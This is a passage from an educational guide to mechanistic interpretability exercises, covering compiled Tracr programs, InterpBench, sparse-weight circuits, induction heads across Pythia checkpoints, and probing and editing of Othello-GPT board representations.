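The head needs a query-key matrix that gives the current and earlier positions a score of 1 and later positions a score of 0. This is the triangular grid above with one more row and column for a fourth token. The compiler also gives the beginning-of-sequence token a score of ½, so that the head attends to it when nothing else matches, and multiplies all the scores by 100. On the input "x a c x", the scores at "c" are 100 for the first three tokens, 50 for the beginning-of-sequence token and 0 for the last "x". After the softmax, the first three tokens each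 get almost exactly a third of the attention. The value-output matrix copies `is_x` into `frac_prevs`, so the head writes (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3.

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, from the first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens the head averages over | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `frac_prevs`, from the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled model also has an attention layer before this MLP and another MLP after the head. These two layers do nothing and are there because the architecture always alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention.

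Counting is harder because attention produces averages. RASP has an operation called `selector_width` that counts how many positions a row selects. To count the l's in "hello", the compiled head attends equally to both l's and the beginning-of-sequence token. The l's have a value of 0 and the beginning-of-sequence token has a value of 1, so the head outputs 1/3. In general it outputs $x = 1/(1+w)$ for a count of $w$, and the next MLP computes $1/x - 1$, which here gives 2.

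### Giving students the weights

A teacher can turn any of these programs into an exercise by compiling it and handing out the weights without the source code. Students then trace which component writes each variable, propose an algorithm and compare it with the program.

Suppose a student concludes that the network above counts the x's and divides by the number of tokens. This explanation predicts every output correctly, and a teacher might have to accept it for a trained network. With this compiled network, the teacher can mark it wrong because the head averages directly and the model never computes the count.

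The comparison should be between mechanisms, not lines of code, because the compiler merges consecutive elementwise operations. A student who finds no purpose for the first attention layer is right. The teacher should also disguise the model, since each variable otherwise has its own axis in the residual stream and students could read much of the program from it. *Tracr* suggests rotating the stream, which leaves the computation unchanged if the weights that read from and write to the stream rotate with it.

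### Testing automated methods

The source program can also be used to test circuit discovery software, which ranks a model's connections by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. The program determines which connections do belong. A common score is the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

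One such method, ACDC, automates the many activation patching experiments that researchers would otherwise run by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that ACDC fully recovered the circuits of toy models when it replaced activations with zeros. This is a useful but fairly easy check. In a compiled model, most weights and activations are already zero and no two variables share a direction, so a method could pass and still fail on a trained network, where components overlap. A method that relies on some property of trained networks could also fail on a compiled model, even if it works on trained ones. *Tracr* therefore treats such tests as a minimum bar.

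### Compressing the answer key

One reply to this objection is to force the variables to share space. *Tracr* keeps the compiled weights fixed and trains a single matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The training rewards both correct outputs and agreement with the original model at each layer. The "x" program worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8, the compressed model mostly kept separate dimensions for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, dropped the dimensions for irrelevant tokens such as "a", and let the position dimensions overlap.

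For a program that sorts numbers, however, compression changed the mechanism. The original model stores each number's target position in a set of on-off dimensions, one for each possible position. The compressed model seems to store the position as a single numerical value. It sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. A student's correct description of the compressed model would not match the source program, so a teacher could no longer rely on the program as an answer key.

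### Training a network to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead trains ordinary-looking networks to follow a chosen circuit. Its method builds on interchange intervention training, which assigns each step of the circuit to a particular head or MLP. During training, a step's value on one input replaces its value on another, in both the circuit and the network. The loss penalises the network if its output then differs from the circuit's.

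This doesn't stop unassigned components from affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which applies when swapping a component outside the circuit changes the output. Components that should have been irrelevant affected the answers without this penalty but had little effect with it. The trained weights also looked much more like those of a normally trained network than compiled weights do.

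The collection has 86 models, of which 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. On the 16 used for the main tests, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to switch off. An earlier comparison, which mostly used circuits people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG, the gradient-based method that also did well on IOI.

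The ranking may partly reflect how the models were made. Their gradients were very small, which could put some gradient-based methods at an unfair disadvantage. The cause may be that training continued until every swap on the validation data gave the right result. Components outside the circuit also started to matter when the researchers replaced activations with zeros, so the circuits may not be entirely correct. The answer key covers only what each head or MLP contributes, not how a head's weights produce that contribution. A teacher could use it to mark a student's claim that a head finds the repeated name, but not the student's account of the matrices inside that head.

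### Programs that a network learns

Other researchers let the network learn its algorithm in training but restrict it so that people can read the result. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen gave every variable its own part of the residual stream, let each head read only one variable for its query, one for its key and one for its value, and turned MLPs into lookup tables. Training starts with soft mixtures of the possible choices and gradually sharpens them until only one choice remains for each component. Software then converts the network into Python.

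On five of seven algorithmic tasks, the best learned program got more than 99% of output tokens right. The code was readable, but the algorithm was not always tidy. Weiss and colleagues could sort with two layers and one attention head, while the best learned sorting program used three layers with eight heads each. A smaller sorting program that Friedman and colleagues examined was about 300 lines long. One of its heads checks for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones, a heuristic that a programmer would be unlikely to write.

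Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, show how readable code can explain an error that testing missed. One program had to report how often each symbol occurs in a sequence. It got every test example right, but when given seven 4s, it answered six. The code showed that it had counted seven correctly but could not output "7", because no training example had needed that answer. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks answered all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols correctly.

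Ranking symbols by frequency was a harder case. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. It had counted the 4s correctly, and "3" was slightly ahead for second place. The learned weights then used the count of 4s to subtract 8.6 from the second-place score for "3" and only 1.4 from the score for "4", which put "4" ahead. Lee and colleagues could explain this error line by line, but they did not recover the whole ranking algorithm.

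### Sparse weights and two dimensions

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained OpenAI models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For a given level of performance on simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in comparable dense models. One model closes a string with the right quotation mark by using one neuron that detects quotes and another that separates single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote, then copies the second neuron's signal. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing than dense models of similar ability.

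Another of these models detects whether a list is nested, and its first step is nearly the program compiled above, with an open bracket in place of "x". A head averages an open-bracket signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. This should fail on long lists, because the average falls as tokens are added. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket over 10. The model did close long nested lists wrongly, and so did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than a diagram of the circuit, and it suggests that compiled mechanisms aren't always unrealistic.

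The small circuits still need to be tested for faithfulness. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* mostly reproduced the size advantage, then applied the same kind of pruning to a nonsense task that required continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although the original model would not be expected to do this. In circuits for real tasks, some nodes responded to different things before and after pruning. These experiments replaced the removed activations with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which might have given more faithful circuits. The problem lies in the pruning rather than in sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero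 weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

*Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (Mahajne and Moldwin, 2026) presents a model whose residual stream has two dimensions, so every internal state can be plotted as a point on a page. After a "+", the model must output the most recent even number. In "4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +", for example, the next token should be 6. The embeddings spread the even numbers apart and bunch the odd ones together, since the model never has to tell odd numbers apart. The query for "+" gives even numbers higher attention scores than odd ones, and later positions higher scores than earlier ones. The attention head then adds a vector that moves the point for "+" into the region where the model predicts 6.

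Training takes 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop, so students could each train a copy and compare their drawings. This would be worth doing because the published account is based on a single training run. The drawings show what the MLP and output layer predict from every point on the page, but not how the MLP's 32 neurons produce those predictions.

### Puzzles without an answer key

In Bau Lab's monthly puzzles, students know the task but have to work out the mechanism. Each puzzle comes with trained weights, a starter notebook and the training code. The puzzle about finding the largest number has two versions, a one-layer transformer for single digits and a two-layer transformer that reads two-digit numbers one digit at a time.

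In the puzzle about counting the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, the network could work in at least two ways. It could mark the first occurrence of each symbol and add up the marks, or it could check which symbols appear anywhere in the sequence and count them. Both methods always give the right count, so testing more sequences can't distinguish them.

An intervention might show how a network counts the distinct symbols in a sequence. If "a" appears twice, a student could set the attention from the final position to the first "a" to zero, without changing the other attention weights. The count should then be one too low if the network adds up first occurrences, but stay the same if it checks which symbols are present, because it can still attend to the second "a". If neither prediction holds, the network probably does something else.

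## Pythia checkpoints and how mechanisms develop

Students can also watch a mechanism form by examining Pythia's checkpoints, copies of the models' weights saved during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints each. All sizes trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order, so a difference between the smallest and largest models at step 2,000 can't come from the data. Researchers can rebuild the batch used at any step.

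### What 154 checkpoints can resolve

Each training step covers 2,097,152 tokens. EleutherAI saved the weights at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000.

| Step | Tokens seen | Tokens since the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.54 billion | 0.27 billion |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.54 billion |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 1.02 billion |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 2.10 billion |
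| 3,000 | 6.29 billion | 2.10 billion |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 2.10 billion |

This spacing is fine for slow changes late in training, where each gap is only 0.7% of the run, but it's coarse for studying how induction heads form. These heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Barez and colleagues report that they formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. Only one Pythia checkpoint, step 2,000, falls in that range. A student might find no induction heads at step 1,000 and several at step 3,000, but couldn't tell whether they took 50 steps to form or 2,000.

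Checkpoints can also be too far apart to show the order of events. In Bau Lab's material for the Northeastern course, previous-token heads form at 1.5 billion tokens and induction heads at 2 billion. Even if these earlier dates were right for Pythia, both kinds of head would first appear in the step 1,000 checkpoint.

### An exercise with induction heads

The Northeastern course asks each team to apply its methods to 8–15 checkpoints, preferably spaced logarithmically, and recommends Pythia. (Its example list includes steps 100 and 300, which Pythia doesn't have.) For induction heads, the exercise could go like this:

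1. Choose Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M, at steps 0, 128, 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000. That makes 39 small models.
2. Compute the induction score of every head at every checkpoint, using the same repeated random sequences. Keep all the scores, because a head that matters early may do something else by the end.
3. Measure the behaviour without looking at attention, using the drop in loss on the second copy of each random sequence and Olsson and colleagues' comparison of the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text.
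4. Measure an ability that doesn't involve copying, such as matching verbs to their subjects. Nearly everything improves early in training, so the copying curve needs something to stand out against.
5. At each checkpoint, ablate the highest-scoring heads, and then the same number of random heads from the same layers.
6. Plot the three sizes together against the number of tokens seen.

### Evidence that the heads cause the behaviour

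Suppose the induction score and the copying ability both rise between steps 1,000 and 3,000. A lot else changes in those steps, so the course page goes too far in suggesting that a circuit is probably necessary for a capability if the two appear together. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that induction heads, name movers, copy-suppression heads and successor heads (which continue sequences such as Monday, Tuesday) all emerge in Pythia between about 2 and 10 billion tokens. Many of these would match the copying curve about as well.

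| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The score and the behaviour rise between the same two checkpoints | They may be related |
| The behaviour improves before any head scores highly | Something else produces at least part of it |
| Ablating high-scoring heads does more harm than ablating random ones | The model uses those heads at that checkpoint |
| Changing when the heads can form changes when the behaviour appears | The formation of the heads helps cause the behaviour |

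The third result depends on a good control. *Reading Without a Reader* compared the top head in each model with 24 random heads, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/25, or 0.04. A model with 70 million parameters is small enough for students to use more random draws. They can also block only the attention to the token after the earlier copy, leaving the rest of the head intact. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) did this in trained models and found that few-shot performance fell about as far as when it removed the heads. That is better evidence that the induction pattern matters, rather than some other function of the same heads.

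To test whether the behaviour appeared because the heads formed, researchers have to change training. Olsson and colleagues altered attention so that the circuit could form within a single layer, and models with more layers also went through the transition earlier. Coincidence wouldn't explain why changing the conditions for the mechanism also changed when the behaviour appeared.

Students could try a small version with a forked run, training two copies of Pythia-70M from step 512. One copy would train as usual, and the other would differ only in ignoring the loss on every token an induction head could predict, as Şahin and colleagues did with a larger model. Reaching step 3,000 takes about 5 billion tokens, which should be manageable on one good GPU. Students would then compare how much earlier text helps each copy predict the tokens that still count toward the loss, because the altered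 loss discourages copying by any means.

Barez and colleagues warn that copying activations from a late checkpoint into an early one can be misleading, because the two checkpoints may represent the same information along different directions. A failed patch could mean only that the early model can't use activations in the late model's format.

### Is the jump real?

A phase change, or phase transition, is a qualitative change in a model over a relatively small increase in training or size. Researchers use the term loosely. Biderman and colleagues applied it to a correlation between accuracy and the frequency of relevant terms in the training data, which appeared after 65,000 steps in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Before using the term, students should check whether their choice of metric or axis produced the jump.

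Suppose a student counts a copy as correct only if the model gets ten tokens in a row right. If the errors are independent, steady improvement on single tokens looks like this:

| Each token right | All ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The second column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, although nothing sudden happened in the model. A cut-off can also make a small change look sudden. *Copy-Paste Language Models* counts a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3, so a head that moves from 0.29 to 0.31 raises the count by one. Small test sets also cause jumps. The Northeastern class exercise on when models learn puns uses 10–15 puns, and with ten puns, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 10 percentage points. Measuring the probability of "interest" after "I used to be a banker,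 but I lost" would give a smoother curve.

The choice of axis can also make a gradual change look sudden. If a score rises in a straight line from 0 at the start of Pythia's training to 1 at the end, it has reached only 0.07 at step 10,000. On a logarithmic axis that begins at step 1, step 10,000 is already 78% of the way across, so the line looks flat and then climbs steeply. On a linear axis, everything before step 3,000 fits into the first 2% of the plot, so even a gradual change there looks abrupt.

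Some jumps remain under these checks. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studied models that fill in missing words and found that a jump stayed abrupt when replotted against the size of the weights, their distance from their starting values or the length of the path they had travelled. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on multiple-choice exams with two continuous measures and still found that performance began to improve only once the overall training loss fell below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random seed fell into two groups on an addition task, even under a continuous metric.

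The average loss can fall smoothly even when a model learns many separate skills abruptly, if it learns them at different times. Conversely, Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many heads gradually became more like induction heads and together produced a sharp change in the model. A student who finds a jump in the model's behaviour but none in any single head may therefore have measured both correctly.

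### The same algorithm with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits through Pythia's training for four simple tasks, including IOI. At each checkpoint of the models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance.

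The models learned each task after a similar number of tokens, whatever their size. Larger models learned faster only up to a point. On IOI, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion, learned about as fast as Pythia-160M. Name movers appeared after 2–8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on IOI.

The heads acting as name movers kept changing during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Its main replacement, head 5.9, lost the role towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 took it on. The model's performance stayed steady throughout. A student who picks the best head at the final checkpoint and traces it backwards would miss head 4.6.

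Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm changed. They first worked out how the finished Pythia-160M does IOI, then measured how much each step contributed at earlier checkpoints and in larger models. The name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the relevant effect, and the other steps generally accounted for more than half. None of the figures shifted dramatically when heads changed roles.

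This is good evidence that the main steps persist, but the test starts from the final algorithm and checks for its presence, so it could miss a second method that explains the remainder. The details also vary between models. Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, but the larger models' circuits do. Copy-suppression heads lower the right answer's score in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia, where they mostly suppress the repeated name. Larger models tend to have circuits with more components, though the set of components changes less during training.

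The similar timing across sizes may be partly due to the models' shared training recipe. All Pythia models use the same data order and batch size, and van der Wal and colleagues note that the learning rate finishes its initial rise at around step 2,000, close to when many of these heads form. Olsson and colleagues found a similar window for induction heads in other models, so Pythia's recipe is probably not the whole explanation. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model family and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

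### Ten runs of the same model

The original suite has one training run per size, so it can't show which details are due to chance in that run. PolyPythias adds nine more runs for each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each new seed changes both the starting weights and the way documents are combined into batches, so comparing these runs can't separate the two effects.

Runs with different seeds had similar average accuracy but differed in their answers to individual questions. By about step 10,000, agreement between runs on multiple-choice questions had settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a four-choice test with evenly spread answers, two runs with this kappa would give the same answer to about 63% of the questions. Agreement had been higher near step 1,000, at about 0.7, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect this was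 because all the models began with the same wrong answers.

Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had sudden spikes in loss and drops in accuracy. Statistics of the weights showed that these runs had departed from the usual course of training long before their accuracy fell. This doesn't yet provide a useful early warning, since predicting final performance reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

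Students can't use a head's number to find its counterpart in another run. The heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so the role of head 4.6 in one run may go to head 4.2 in the next. It makes more sense to compare the highest score in each layer, or the step at which any head passes a chosen score. By these measures, development can be quite regular. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads emerged at roughly the same checkpoints in every Pythia-14M run it examined. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked heads that help with ambiguous words through nine Pythia-14M seeds at all 154 checkpoints, or 1,386 models in total. Each model is small enough that a student could repeat the study.

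*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against treating a circuit from one seed as definitive. In the induction exercise, a class could divide the ten Pythia-70M runs among students and plot the results together.

### Following features instead of heads

Researchers can also track features, using dictionaries of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns from a model's activations or weights, but matching a feature across checkpoints is difficult. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tried this on the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M. A dictionary trained on the final checkpoint failed on early ones. Dictionaries trained separately at each checkpoint had no common numbering, so feature 12 in one was unrelated to feature 12 in the next.

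In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several checkpoints but give each feature a separate direction at each checkpoint. They estimated how much removing each feature would harm subject–verb agreement at each checkpoint, then divided each estimate by the feature's total across checkpoints. If the estimated effects at three checkpoints are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the feature matters mostly at the last one. Effects of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.08 give the same proportions, so the proportions should be read alongside the size of the effects.

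In Pythia-1B, accuracy on agreement rose from near chance at 128 million training tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. At 1 billion tokens, the important features included some that detected particular word fragments, such as "-ans". By 4 billion, the model also had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people. Accuracy then levelled off, but new features kept appearing, including one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", so accuracy alone would not have shown that the model was still changing.

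The labels are people's interpretations of example texts, and features from early checkpoints are especially hard to interpret. The effects are estimated from gradients, so removing a feature might have a different result. Comparing three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 12 hours on an A100 GPU, so this is more of a project than a homework exercise.

### Pythia's age and the newer suites

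Biderman and colleagues prioritized consistency across model sizes over the best performance, and in 2023 their models performed about as well as the older OPT and BLOOM families. They trained Pythia on the Pile, an English collection from 2020, for 300 billion tokens, which is little by current standards. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) calls Pythia an earlier generation and excludes every model below 410 million parameters because of poor performance. Students can run these smaller models most easily, and the largest PolyPythias model has only 410 million parameters.

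Pythia models also go through only the first stage of training, which uses raw text. Commercial assistants then go through post-training, in which developers train the model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Researchers can't tell from Pythia's own checkpoints whether a circuit survives post-training.

The most obvious replacement for Pythia is OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *OLMo* (2024) introduced the first version, released with more than 500 checkpoints, its training data and tools for inspecting the data used at each step. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), OLMo 2 performs about as well as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on English academic tests. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained on about 4 trillion tokens in its main stage, 13 times as many as Pythia. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints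 from all three stages of OLMo 3's pretraining.

Pythia has more checkpoints from early training than OLMo. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that the first available checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B comes after 1 billion tokens, by which point Pythia already has ten. Pythia is also still the easier choice for comparing many sizes or seeds. OLMo suits questions about long training and more capable models, and the Northeastern pun exercise already uses it through NDIF's remote service.

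Students can also use OLMo 2 1B to continue the induction exercise into post-training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the model's public versions: the base model, one trained on example answers, one trained on pairs of better and worse answers, one trained by reinforcement learning, and the final assistant. A student could run the same random sequences through all five and see whether the same heads still copy.

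## Othello and chess transformers and the idea of a world model

Board games are a good place to test whether a sequence model has a world model, an internal representation of the situation that its data describe. In a game, that situation is the position on the board, which a short program can work out from the moves, whereas nobody can write down the complete state of the world that Pythia's training text describes.

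The term "world model" covers claims of different strength. The weakest is that a probe can read the board from the model's activations. A stronger claim is that the model uses the board, so that editing the representation changes the predicted moves to match. The strongest is that the representation follows the rules of the game, so that every move updates it correctly and two games that reach the same position by different routes lead to the same predictions.

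### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and every trapped disc changes colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times during a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-style transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token, so the input contained no board and nothing to indicate that C4 is next to C5. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time in the random-game version and 5.17% of the time in the championship version. Memorised games can't explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02%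 when the researchers left out every game that opened with C5, a quarter of the possible games.

To test whether the model represents the board, Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations after each layer to classify every square as black, white or empty, and held out a fifth of the examples for testing. In the model trained on random games, the best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares, while the best probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7%. They concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

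They then tested whether the model uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. For each of 1,000 positions, they picked one disc and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output changed to the opposite colour. They repeated the adjustment in every later layer, because later layers also draw on unedited information. They then took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted wrong and missing moves. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. This is strong evidence that the model uses the representation to predict moves.

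### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the same network does represent the board linearly. Instead of labelling discs "black" and "white", Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled them "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

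A little algebra shows why the old labels failed. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when $mt = 1$. A linear probe that reads both values computes a score

$$a\,m + b\,t + c$$

The scores for the two black cases, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, add up to $2c$, and so do the scores for the two white cases, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The two sums are equal, so no choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ can make both black scores positive and both white scores negative. The nonlinear probes succeeded because a probe with a hidden layer can combine $m$ and $t$.

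The linear probes' accuracy of roughly 75–80% was a clue, because a probe could score about 76% by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of the rest. About 53% of squares are empty in an average position, and guessing would get about half of the other 47% right. The attention patterns were another clue, since some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

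Nanda and colleagues describe the mistake as "projecting our preconceptions". A person looking at a board naturally labels the pieces black and white, but the rules are the same for both players, so a model that predicts legal moves can treat the two colors alike. A failed linear probe shows only that the model does not encode those labels linearly at that layer. When a nonlinear probe does much better, students should try other labels before concluding that the representation is nonlinear.

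The new labels also made editing simpler. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer changed a disc's colour as effectively as gradient descent had, with 0.10 errors on average. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) reports that Karvonen (2024) similarly edited the board in language models trained on chess, and that the models then produced moves that were legal on the edited board.

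### What a probe score is worth

Without such edits, a high probe score is hard to interpret. The probe may have learned the task itself, or the answer may be easy to work out from the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) check for the first problem by training the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they give every word one of 45 tags at random and keep it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can succeed only by memorising the tag for each word. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

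On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one large hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorising the random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

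Another check is to run the same probe on an untrained network. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that started from the same word vectors. Selectivity differed more, at 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. Accuracy alone would suggest that training added almost nothing.

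A high score on a control task may not come from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) suggests that the activations may also help. The random labels in a control task should also match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work in a patching experiment. Success depends partly on how far along the reasoning an activation comes from, so one of the paper's control tasks gives each position its own random label.

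In Othello, the obvious shortcut is to remember who played each disc and ignore the flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well this works, without examining Othello-GPT.

| Method | Labels | Squares correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "empty" | Either | 53% |
| Best probe on an untrained network, Li and colleagues | Black/white | 75% |
| Best linear probe on Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues | Black/white | 80% |
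| Disc placement without flips, Garg | Black/white | 80% |
| Best nonlinear probe on Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues | Black/white | 98% |
| Disc placement without flips, Garg | Mine/yours | 81% |
| Best linear probe on Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues | Mine/yours | 99.6% |

Small gaps in accuracy mean little because the samples of games differ. An accuracy of 80% is no better than ignoring the flips would give. The mine/yours probe scores far above that baseline, so it must be using some information about how discs change colour.

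Students can repeat these comparisons on a smaller version of Othello. In the blog post *othello gpt 0* (2025), a model with 6 million parameters predicts legal moves on a 6 × 6 board 99.97% of the time. Students need only a program that replays the games to compute the no-flips baseline.

### Boards that probes can read but not edit

Brodjian and colleagues trained the same 25-million-parameter transformer on standard Othello and three simpler games. Two of the simpler games let a player place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and two have no flipping. Decoding scores run from 0, for guessing each square's most common state, to 1, for perfect decoding. The edit score is −1 if the model's predictions still match the original board and +1 if they match the edited one.

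| Game | Decoded from the moves alone | Decoded from the model | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 |
| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 |

All the probes are linear, and the edits move the activations along the directions the probes found. The two middle edit scores varied considerably between training runs.

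In the last game, any given square always ends up the same colour, so a probe needs to know only which squares are occupied. The probe scored perfectly even on an untrained network. The model doesn't need to represent colour separately to predict moves, and edits had no effect. This game is therefore the clearest example of a board that a probe can decode but the model doesn't use.

The third game is harder to interpret because its legal moves depend on colour. A different method, which learns to write activations directly from a board, succeeded there when the researchers fitted it to a single point in the game. An edit can fail because the researcher has the wrong direction, just as a probe can fail because the labels are wrong.

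Edits to the standard model's board representation worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6, apparently because the model had by then turned the board into a list of legal moves. The representation may be fairly general, though. According to Brodjian and colleagues' summary of *MetaOthello* (2026), a transformer trained on several variants of Othello largely uses the same board representation for all of them.

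### Many local rules

A program that plays Othello would store the position and update it after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this over a full game because each update would need the result of the previous one, and the model has only 8 layers, while a game can last 60 moves.

Researchers who analysed parts of the Othello model in 2024 found many rules tied to particular squares. One neuron in an early layer responds when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", which is right if the move captured discs in that row. The neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Its response also doesn't depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it sometimes fires when there was no capture, and later layers have to correct the result.

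The researchers found 610 neurons closer to the output that detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT uses many independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm. The dispute resembles the one over arithmetic in language models, where many neurons each contribute a simple pattern.

The model can use these heuristics and still represent the board, since many of them compute it and the editing experiments show that later layers use it. But the heuristics make it less certain that the representation stays correct in unusual positions. Nanda and colleagues had also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. When few squares are left, the model may be able to predict legal moves without the full position. Editing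 the board representation still changed its late-game predictions, so the model seems to have both the shortcut and the board representation.

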